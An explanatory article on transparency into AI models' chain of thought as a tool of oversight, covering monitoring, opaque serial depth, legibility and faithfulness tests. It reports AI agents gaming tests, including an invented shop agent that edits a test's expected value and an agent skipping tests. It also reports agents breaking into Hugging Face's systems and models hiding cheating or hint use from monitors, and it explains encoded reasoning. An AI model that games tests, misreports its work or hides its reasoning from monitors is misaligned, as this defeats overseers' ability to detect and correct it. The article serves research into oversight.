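# Transparency into model reasoning as a requirement for overseeing general-purpose AI models

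## What counts as a model's reasoning, and who needs to see it

Transparency into model reasoning is the degree to which the people overseeing an AI model can find out how it reached an answer or chose an action. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of tasks, and companies build them into many products. Since late 2024, the leading models have worked through hard problems in writing before they answer. Overseers read this text, called the chain of thought (CoT), to learn why a model acted as it did. This transparency matters more now that the same models work as agents, which use tools to take actions such as editing files or browsing the web, over many steps with little human input.

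### How a model comes to write its reasoning down

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple numerical units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the network is good at predicting text. To write, the model takes the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through the layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A page of prose takes several hundred such passes. The model's only input at each pass is the text so far and the numbers it has already computed from that text.

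An ordinary language model begins its answer with the first token it produces. A reasoning model first writes out some working, which can run to many pages. Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and training strengthens whatever working led to correct answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and defends that answer. A reasoning model tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and settles on the coffee bean. The difference is large on harder problems. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 74% on a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with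 one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o.

With an agent, the working comes between actions as well as before the final answer. Here is an invented example. A programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test in the code of an online shop. (A test is a short program that checks whether another piece of code gives the right result.) The agent opens the files and writes:

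> The test expects 90.00 but the discount function returns 89.99. The rounding probably happens too early. Fixing that means changing the tax code too. It's quicker to change the expected value in the test to 89.99, and then everything passes.

The model edits one line of the test, runs all the tests and reports, "The failing test now passes." The report is true, but the shop still charges the wrong price. Real cases are similar. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an agent instructed to make a set of tests pass. The agent set out a way to skip every test in its chain of thought, and in its next action it added the code to do so.

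### Raw text, summaries and activations

"The model's reasoning" can mean three things in a case like this, and a transparency rule could require very little if it doesn't specify which of them it covers.

The raw chain of thought is the text exactly as the model wrote it, including the sentence about changing the expected value. A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version shown in its place. For the shop's agent, it might read, "I found a rounding mismatch between the function and its test and brought the two into line." That is all true, but it leaves out that the agent saw the proper repair and passed it over. The activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing the text, many thousands for each token. Nobody can read them directly, and researchers need special tools to extract even simple facts from them.

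Strictly speaking, a model's computation is its activations, which people can't read as an account of its reasoning. The raw chain of thought is readable but covers only the part of the work that the model does in words. A summary is a separate text describing the chain of thought, so it isn't a full account either.

Most people who use these models see summaries at best. Anthropic tells its business customers that the visible "thinking" text is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that many of its models return this text only on request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing reasoning only in summarised form. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to show users the raw reasoning of the company's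 open-weight gpt-oss models, which is not possible with its hosted models.

### Where the idea of reading it came from

Researchers had discussed checking models' written reasoning for some years before o1 made the idea practical. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its September 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI wrote that a hidden chain of thought could let it "read the mind" of the model, for instance to look for signs that the model was manipulating a user, provided the text was faithful and legible. OpenAI added that developers must not train the chain of thought to comply with company policy or please users, because it would then stop being informative. But a text that nobody has trained to be presentable may contain things a company does not want to publish. OpenAI decided to hide the raw version from users and show them a summary written by a model, and it named competitive advantage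 among its reasons.

In March 2025 OpenAI followed this up with experiments. It used GPT-4o to monitor the chains of thought of a newer model in training, and GPT-4o caught many attempts to cheat on coding tasks. When OpenAI penalised the model for suspicious thoughts, some cheating stopped, but the monitor could no longer detect most of the rest.

The idea became a common research programme in July 2025 with a position paper by 41 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued that written reasoning offers an unusual chance to oversee AI and that developers could easily lose it. The argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models at the time, in which information moves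 only upwards through a fixed number of layers during each pass. A result that emerges at the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it on the next pass. A sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory.

A monitor might find something in the text for two reasons, one much stronger than the other. Sometimes the model cannot do the task without writing, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity. In other cases it could, but tends to write anyway, which they call propensity. The shop's agent is a case of propensity, since changing one number in a test takes hardly any thought and another model might have done it without writing anything. Planning a long intrusion into a computer network is more likely to be a case of necessity. Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much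 of monitoring's success up to then came from each. They also accepted that even on a hard task, the model might not write down the incriminating part of its reasoning.

Training also affects what a model's reasoning shows. When a user asks an ordinary model to "think step by step", the steps it writes are under the same training pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. If developers follow the advice not to train a reasoning model's chain of thought directly, training rewards the chain of thought only for the answer it leads to. The chain of thought can therefore still show an intention that training would penalize in the answer.

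The paper by Korbak and colleagues is a position paper that draws on other people's experiments, and many of its authors worked for the companies whose models it discusses. It makes no recommendation for or against showing the chain of thought to users. Doing so would let users notice and report problems, but Korbak and colleagues feared that it would also push companies, for legal and reputational reasons, to train the text to look safe, making it unreliable as evidence. Publishing raw reasoning to everyone could therefore defeat the purpose of publishing it, which is a good reason to ask who needs to see it.

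### Three tasks of oversight

*Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May 2026, divides oversight into three tasks: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. It defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and academia, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. Their main finding is that current oversight depends on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless someone acts, and they describe more than twenty ways this could happen. These are informed judgements, not measurements. In a post summarising the report, Taylor notes that the experts do not necessarily endorse all of its recommendations.

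The report covers more than reasoning. Its short companion, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four things to monitor: activations, the chain of thought, actions in the outside world, and messages between AI systems. It rates the chain of thought as currently the most informative for monitoring. How much of the chain of thought a person needs to see depends on the task and their position.

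**Auditing before release.** The developer does most of the auditing, sometimes with an outside evaluator, an independent or government body that tests models under agreed terms. Both need the raw chain of thought from many test runs, because test results can mislead. A model may fail a task because of a bug in the test software, or behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested, and its reasoning often shows this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a precedent for outside access, a pilot risk assessment in which several developers gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought.

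A regulator will seldom run such tests itself, so it needs enough information to check the developer's account of them. This could be the underlying traces or a report from an evaluator who has read the traces. A business deciding whether to buy a model probably needs only the published results, if someone independent has been able to verify them.

**Monitoring in use.** A monitor is a person or system that reads a model's reasoning or actions to detect a given behaviour. A model in use produces too much text for people to read it all, so the monitor is usually a second model. When it flags something, the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or pass the case to a person. The developer can run the monitor on the raw reasoning, which is produced on its own servers. A business that builds a product on a hosted model has full records of what the agent did in the business's systems,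 but it gets only a summary of the agent's reasoning, or nothing. It would need an open-weight model or a special agreement to run its own monitor on the raw reasoning.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the opposite problem for individual users, who face intermediate steps and outputs in greater volume and at greater speed than they can meaningfully review. Sending them the raw chain of thought as well would make that worse. The shop's programmer would benefit more from one timely, accurate sentence saying that the agent is about to change the test instead of the code. A summary is therefore the right format for a user, but someone with access to the raw text has to check the summaries against it.

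Regulators play little part in live monitoring. They are interested in whether a monitor is running and how much of the activity it covers.

**Investigating incidents.** An investigator needs records that someone decided in advance to keep: the raw chain of thought, the actions and their results, and enough detail about the model and its instructions to rerun the episode. Taylor lists such logs among the report's recommendations to developers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. METR later carried out a brief independent investigation of the agents' reasoning and behaviour. Hugging Face could at first see only the agents' actions.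 A business or user harmed by an agent will usually also start with only the actions, and depends on the developer, or on a regulator with the power to demand records, for the rest.

### Five conditions

All of this supposes that the chain of thought is worth reading. Davies and Bearman, whose report appeared in November 2026, break that supposition into five conditions:

1. The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
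2. It is in readable human language.
3. It is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation the model actually performed.
4. A monitor that reads it catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading it adds something to watching the model's actions alone.

They call this a chain because a break at one link undoes the links after it. In the shop's case, the chain could have broken almost anywhere. The agent might have changed the test without writing anything, or written in a shorthand no person could follow. It might have settled on the shortcut at once and then written a plausible justification for it, which is the kind of failure faithfulness tests check for. Or it might have written its reasoning as openly as it did in the example, and the monitor might have missed it.

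The fifth condition matters less in this example, because anyone who looks at the edit can see that the agent changed the test, so the reasoning adds little. The reasoning would add far more if the agent had hidden a fault somewhere in 10,000 lines of new code, a case OpenAI used to explain why watching actions will not be enough.

Davies and Bearman do not claim that their list of five conditions is complete, though every failure they found in the research literature breaks at least one of them. They use the list to audit what three leading developers disclose. They treat access by outsiders as the indicator for the first condition, because the disappearance of readable reasoning would be the earliest outward sign of trouble, and as the means of verifying the other four. Access is not a condition of its own, but a transparency requirement should probably list it separately, because a chain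 of thought could meet all five conditions on the developer's own servers and still be useless to a regulator who never receives it.

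## How much of the reasoning is written in readable text

Davies and Bearman's first two conditions are that the model needs the written reasoning and that people can read it. Korbak and colleagues gave a reason to expect the first, since a transformer can carry a result from its top layer back to its bottom layer only by writing a token. But their argument doesn't show how much a model can work out before it has to write anything. Researchers study this either by calculating from a model's design how long a computation can fit between one token and the next, or by stopping a model from writing and seeing which problems it still solves. Both approaches became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more without writing than the company's earlier models could.

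### Counting the steps between two tokens

A transformer does a huge amount of work in each pass, most of it in parallel. This suits problems that can be split into independent parts. For example, a roomful of helpers can add up 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the 512 results in pairs, and so on. But they would play out a chess game barely faster than one person, because each move depends on the position left by the previous move. A pass has a fixed number of layers, so the model can do only a fixed number of rounds before it has to write something down.

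*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure for this idea. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. The three Google DeepMind researchers calculate it by representing the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them or taking the larger, or transforms a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output.

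Their smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result (two steps). Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights at once (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output multiplies and adds in the same way (three steps). The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

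Many circuits can compute the same function, so the formal definition uses the shallowest one: depth(f) = min over C of max over P of length(P), where C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes f, and P is any path through C. The size limit excludes a lookup table that stores every answer. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues find a circuit that computes the function and report its depth as an upper bound. They count each token the model writes as interpretable, so the depth count restarts at every token.

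For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the bounds are 4,490, 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662 steps at the longest text each model accepts. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 × log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. Writing a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens raises this model's bound to more than 11 million steps, because the model can run up to 1,000 such stretches of computation in a row, with a readable token after each.

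A larger model doesn't necessarily have greater depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a calculator that estimates depth in seconds rather than the hours it takes by hand, though it overstates the Gemma figures by about 28%. It gives a depth of 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters that uses only a fraction of them for each token, compared with 11,268 for the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. The larger model has only 28 layers, which probably explains much of the gap.

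Complexity theory, the study of how much time and other computing resources problems require, gives only a loose idea of what a model can do in 11,662 steps. If some widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems once they grow large, including planning ahead under uncertainty. But this result describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so an overseer can't use it to determine whether a model could work out a particular harmful plan between two tokens.

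### What counts as a readable step

The count also depends heavily on which steps qualify as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to judgement. They suggest checking whether someone who sees only the text can answer questions about what the model was doing, and whether training pushed the text towards human writing more than towards anything else. They warn that the second check could fail if developers scale up reinforcement learning, which rewards a chain of thought for being useful.

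In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replace the judgement with a rule. They call their version NLS depth. A token counts as a readable break if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, such as text, code or images. The developer must also not have added symbols for the model's private use, or rebuilt the model so that its tokens stand for another kind of data, such as encoded activations.

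The rule doesn't account for changes that ordinary later training makes to the text, so a developer can calculate NLS depth before training begins. As a result, a model whose chain of thought has turned to gibberish gets the same figure as one that writes plain English. Redwood Research accepts this limitation and recommends using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability. It wants the measure to separate today's models from designs that would hardly need text at all.

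For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂D + log₂T + 17)

Here D is the number of activations per token in each layer, T is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. For an invented model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and room for 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and a pass has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160.

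If the developer sends the activations through the same 60 layers twice before the model picks a token, the model has no more parameters, but its depth doubles to 10,320, the same as an ordinary model with 120 layers. Four passes give a depth of 20,640. Among open-weight models with a chain of thought, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown so slowly in recent years that doubling it through looping would match years of ordinary scaling.

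The measure is imperfect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, gets a high figure because it has long sequences of operations that involve very little computing, and Redwood attributes this to its own definition of the measure. Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, also has a high depth for its number of layers, but Redwood considers that model's design itself somewhat concerning.

### Designs that need less text

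Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does in its activations and never writes as text. Every model does some within each pass, and several designs allow more. The looped model in the example uses recurrent depth, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues explored in their 2025 paper *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. The number of rounds in such designs can vary, so the same model can run at different depths. Coconut, which researchers at Meta developed in 2024, goes further by feeding the model's final activations straight back in as the next input, without producing a token.

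By a rough calculation, a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the activations behind it hold over 32,000 bits even in a small model with 2,048 activations of 16 bits each. Davies and Bearman think competition may tempt developers to remove this bottleneck, though no developer has confirmed doing so in a leading model.

The table shows how quickly depth grows in each design, leaving out constant factors. L is the number of layers, and R is the number of times the model runs through them. The looped row follows Redwood Research, and the others follow Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

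| Design | Longest stretch without readable text | How depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass | L × (log T + log D) |
| Looped transformer | One pass, R times round the layers | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up the layers and along the whole text | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | All the latent steps together | L × latent steps × (log T + log D) |
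| Memory that stores activations | Everything that fed into the memory | No limit from L, T or D |

The final row matters most for agents, which often keep notes for later or pass messages to one another. If the notes and messages are text, the longest chain of unreadable steps in the whole system is no longer than in a single pass. An agent that stored activations instead could keep building on earlier unreadable steps for as long as it ran.

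However, low opaque depth doesn't guarantee that a model explains its reasoning. Text diffusion models produce a whole passage at once and then revise it repeatedly. Their opaque depth is low because every draft consists of tokens, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that a series of drafts may not lay out the reasoning as a chain of thought often does.

### What Astra can do without writing

A model's depth limits how much it can work out without writing its reasoning down. To measure how much it can actually work out this way, testers have to make it answer without a chain of thought. The UK's AISI did this with competition maths problems and expressed the result as a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for problems that the model solves half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes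 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answers in a single pass, which takes a computer far less than a minute.

AISI warned that it had little time for testing and that the figure might be too high, because Astra may have encountered some of the problems in training. But OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when it was prevented from reasoning. These included tasks that the model must answer immediately with a number, so it can't put its working in the answer or in its tool use.

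*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate attempt with 37 sets of problems. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the researchers didn't have enough hard problems to find its limit. A fit to the 31 sets with the shortest answers gave an estimate of two and a half hours, with enormous uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter objected that Astra might solve some problems that take people more than two hours, and would say only that its horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

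The objection seems right, so the upper end of that range deserves little weight. Even the lower end is striking, given that the same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

The ability also varies widely between tasks, which a single number doesn't show. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, Astra solved 55% without writing, compared with 1% for the earlier GPT-5.5. On sudoku the score rose only from 25% to 31%, and on KenKen, a similar number puzzle, the post's estimate of Astra's horizon is 15 seconds. A half-hour horizon on competition maths therefore doesn't imply a half-hour horizon for plotting without text. Nobody has shown how well Astra plans without text in the situations that overseers worry about.

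In the same experiments, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to a prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. The length of a chain of thought is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning it records.

OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. This gives an overseer less to read, and it is the main reason Astra scored worse in tests of monitoring. The original argument still holds for longer work, since in OpenAI's tests Astra could not solve maths problems that required extended written working without showing that working. Even then, a model may leave out an important part of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026)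 describes hard medical diagnoses that models could not make without writing out their reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the models almost never mentioned it.

### The dispute over Astra's architecture

At the start of September 2026, just before the system card appeared, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing a person who knew about the model's development. The report alarmed many safety researchers because a looped model is a step towards the designs they most wanted companies to avoid. The AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Red Alert* that OpenAI was about to cross a safety "redline".

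Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within hours. He said that the computation depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race to build models nobody could monitor. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-authored the 2025 position paper that had asked developers to report such changes.

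Some critics were partly reassured, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who called the design less bad than he had assumed and urged companies to go no further. Others had argued from the start that a modest amount of looping changes little because it resembles adding more layers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also accepted, from the first report, that the looping seemed limited and that Astra still relied on written reasoning. He worried more that OpenAI or a competitor would next increase the looping until a model reasons almost entirely in its activations.

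Pachocki's assurance rules out the extreme designs in the table, but it is hard to use for finer distinctions. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and Pachocki did not say how he counted. In the worked example, an ordinary 60-layer model and the same model with every layer looped twice differ by exactly a factor of two, so his statement is compatible with the report. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the looped design. Greenblatt's worry is about future models, so no figure for Astra could settle it.

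People also disagree about whether the architecture caused Astra's decline in monitorability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out the two main explanations. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and so need fewer words to recover from them, or the loops may let it do more work per token. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who was by then at OpenAI, publicly gave the first explanation, attributing the decline to a jump in intelligence. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

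In the system card, OpenAI writes that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater controllability, meaning its ability to shape its chain of thought when instructed to. OpenAI gives no such assurance about Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which is where extra depth would be most likely to help. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported the assurance as if it covered the whole decline in monitorability.

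Outside researchers have few models to experiment on. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* identifies only one open family of capable reasoning models, Ouro, that lets researchers vary the number of loops, and it warns against generalising from that family. OpenAI could run a much better test by training two versions of a model that differ only in looping.

### Better pretraining also reduces the need to write

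Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure success at it by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after the system card, gives better pretraining as one reason for the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring, because it makes models much smarter even when they write nothing.

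Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes more systematically. A team led by Jeffrey Wang compared the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. The team tracked two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase how well models control their chains of thought. The team calls both proxies imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

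In the Astra dispute, this result supports OpenAI's claim that monitorability can fall without any change of design. It also shows that design can matter, as the critics suspected, although a general finding can't show how much it mattered for Astra. In December 2026, the LessWrong author draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link between perplexity and monitorability in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and called on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

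If pretraining is the main cause, the outlook is in one way worse than if looping were, because a company can decide not to loop its models but is much less likely to give up the better prediction that makes them more capable. A limit on depth would still usefully exclude the most opaque designs, but it would not keep models' need for written reasoning constant across generations.

Developers may also be able to train models to write more of what a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that such training improved monitorability in several settings, including in models that had already become harder to monitor. It remains unclear whether the gains survive further training, especially as models get better at working without text.

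### When the text exists but is hard to follow

*Monitorability Is Trainable* also distinguishes three failures that look alike from outside. The chain of thought may lack the information, it may contain the information in a form that people or other models can't easily understand, or it may be clear and the monitor may still get it wrong. Legibility, which is how easily a human can follow the text, concerns the second failure.

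A model's reasoning starts out readable because the model learned to write from human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the answers the reasoning leads to, with no extra reward for full sentences. The effect is visible in an excerpt of GPT-5.5's raw reasoning in the Astra system card, from a test with an awkward formatting instruction: "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction". The wording is ungrammatical but still easy to understand.

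The drift could go further. The agent that changed the online shop's test might have written, "Exp 90.00, got 89.99, round early, fix hits tax, edit exp cheaper." A programmer who knew the code would still see what it was about to do. If it had written, "Disc mismatch, T-side heavy, go E," the text would record the same decision, but probably nobody would spot it.

AISI places Astra at the readable end of this range, but found that its reasoning is more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand the raw text, but phrases with no clear meaning have become more common. AISI expects that some of these phrases, but not all, would make sense to a reader who knew the relevant background, such as the categories OpenAI uses for cybersecurity requests. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret"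 in a post quoted by The Stack.

AISI did this analysis on single exchanges. It also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of a long task. If that holds up, ratings based on short conversations will overstate how legible agents' reasoning is, and this is the reasoning overseers most need to read.

Developers have no standard way to report any of this. In July 2026, in the first version of Davies and Bearman's report, Davies and Oliver Guest proposed that developers publish the share of reasoning tokens that are human language. In the updated version, Davies and Bearman instead propose a legibility score, which raters assign using a standard rubric for how easily a human can follow the reasoning. The change makes sense because nearly every token in GPT-5.5's clipped sentences is an English word, so the share of human-language tokens would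 not reveal the drift.

For now, developers' descriptions are hard to compare. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but that its chain of thought remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic has raised concerns about the monitorability of its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Without a shared rubric, nobody can tell whether "legible" for Argon describes more or less readable reasoning than AISI's "generally possible to understand" for Astra.

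A rubric would also have to specify the reader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that researchers typically use language models instead of people for such tests because models are much faster. A model may be able to follow shorthand that a human investigator could not, so a model rater's scores need checking against those of human readers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat coherent, readable text only as a basic sanity check, because a person could read it and still not understand what the model was doing.

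## Whether the written reasoning reflects the model's computation

A chain of thought can be clear and fluent and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Measuring faithfulness, the match between the text and the computation, would require an independent record of that computation, which nobody has. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that there is no gold metric, so existing tests are proxies. A tester changes part of the question or the chain of thought and uses the effect on the answer to infer what the text contributed.

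### Three failures and their tests

The written reasoning of the agent that edited the online shop's test could have been unfaithful in several ways. For example, the agent might have chosen the edit immediately and justified it afterwards, which researchers call post-hoc rationalisation.

The agent might instead have needed the extra computation that writing allows, but written remarks about code style while it worked out the edit in its activations. The text would then have supported the computation without describing it. Or the agent might have written an ordinary-looking analysis in which a detail of the wording, such as "perhaps" instead of "maybe", stored a fact that it read back later. Researchers call this steganography or encoded reasoning.

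Davies and Bearman match each failure to a test, because no single test detects them all.

| Failure | What the tester does | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Justification made up after the answer is fixed | Plants a hint in the question | The hint changes the answer, but the text never mentions it |
| Text that supports computation without describing it | Deletes, damages or replaces the chain of thought | Irrelevant text of the same length works just as well |
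| Meaning hidden in the wording | Rewords the chain of thought but keeps its sense | The model does worse with the reworded text |

The matching in the table is approximate. For example, deleting the chain of thought also helps to detect rationalisation, because a model that gives the same answer without the text probably didn't need the text to find it.

### The hint test

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 multiple-choice questions and records its answers. The tester then asks them again with an added line, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", always naming an option the model did not choose the first time. The model switches to the hinted option on 80 questions. A second model reads those 80 chains of thought and finds that 32 mention the hint. The faithfulness score excludes the 120 questions on which the model did not switch, so it is 32 / 80 = 40%.

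Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of reasoning problems. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". Biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

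Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. Reasoning models, whose training rewards useful written reasoning, might have disclosed more. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models writing that a question contains no hint while demonstrably using one.

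These scores are low, but the 40% in the example is hard to interpret. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the 80 switches might have happened without the hint. If a rerun without the hint moves 10 answers to the same options, the hint probably caused only about 70 switches. A model may also mention a hint without relying on it, because it may repeat everything in the prompt before it starts to reason. Finally, the score covers only the influence that the tester planted, so a model could report every professor's opinion and still omit whatever usually sways it.

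A model used to check whether chains of thought mention a hint can make mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared their model's results with their own labels. The model found only 31% of the mentions they had labeled, and only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. They reran their main comparisons on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

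Zaman and Srivastava object mainly to the logic of the hint test. A chain of thought compresses a computation spread across a whole network, so it has to leave things out, and an omission is different from a false account. By the hint test, at least 80% of the cases from three small models were unfaithful. But when Zaman and Srivastava replaced these chains of thought with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model. The text had therefore contributed to the answer without naming the hint. They also gave models the question without the hint, but with the chain of thought written for the hinted version. This raised the probability of the hinted answer, so part of the hint's influence had passed through text that never mentioned it.

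Sampling more often helped with one kind of hint, the professor's opinion. One model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts hardly helped the small models when the hint was hidden metadata or marks beside an option.

This is a good reason not to read a 40% score as "60% of the reasoning is false", but it is less reassuring for oversight. A monitor usually sees only one chain of thought for each action, so it still misses an influence that would have appeared in some other attempt. If that influence makes the action dangerous, it matters little to the monitor whether the text was unfaithful or merely incomplete.

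### Deleting, damaging and rewording the text

Hint tests are used to find what the written reasoning leaves out. To find out whether the reasoning affects the answer at all, testers have to alter it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 100 chains of thought for each question.

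"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" describes a test in which researchers cut each chain of thought short and made the model answer immediately. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, so most of it was probably written after the model had settled on an answer. On algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

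The experimenters also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model followed the altered reasoning to a wrong answer, as it should if its written reasoning is faithful.

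One of the other two changes replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots. This gave no improvement over having no chain of thought, so the models were not using the extra tokens for silent computation. In the other, a second model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed, which is evidence against a hidden code. But on seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did, so the more capable model could more often reach its answer without the text.

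Three years later, the result with the dots no longer held for every model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 leading models filler, such as lists of animals or numbers, and then made them answer immediately. The filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, even though it was the same for every question.

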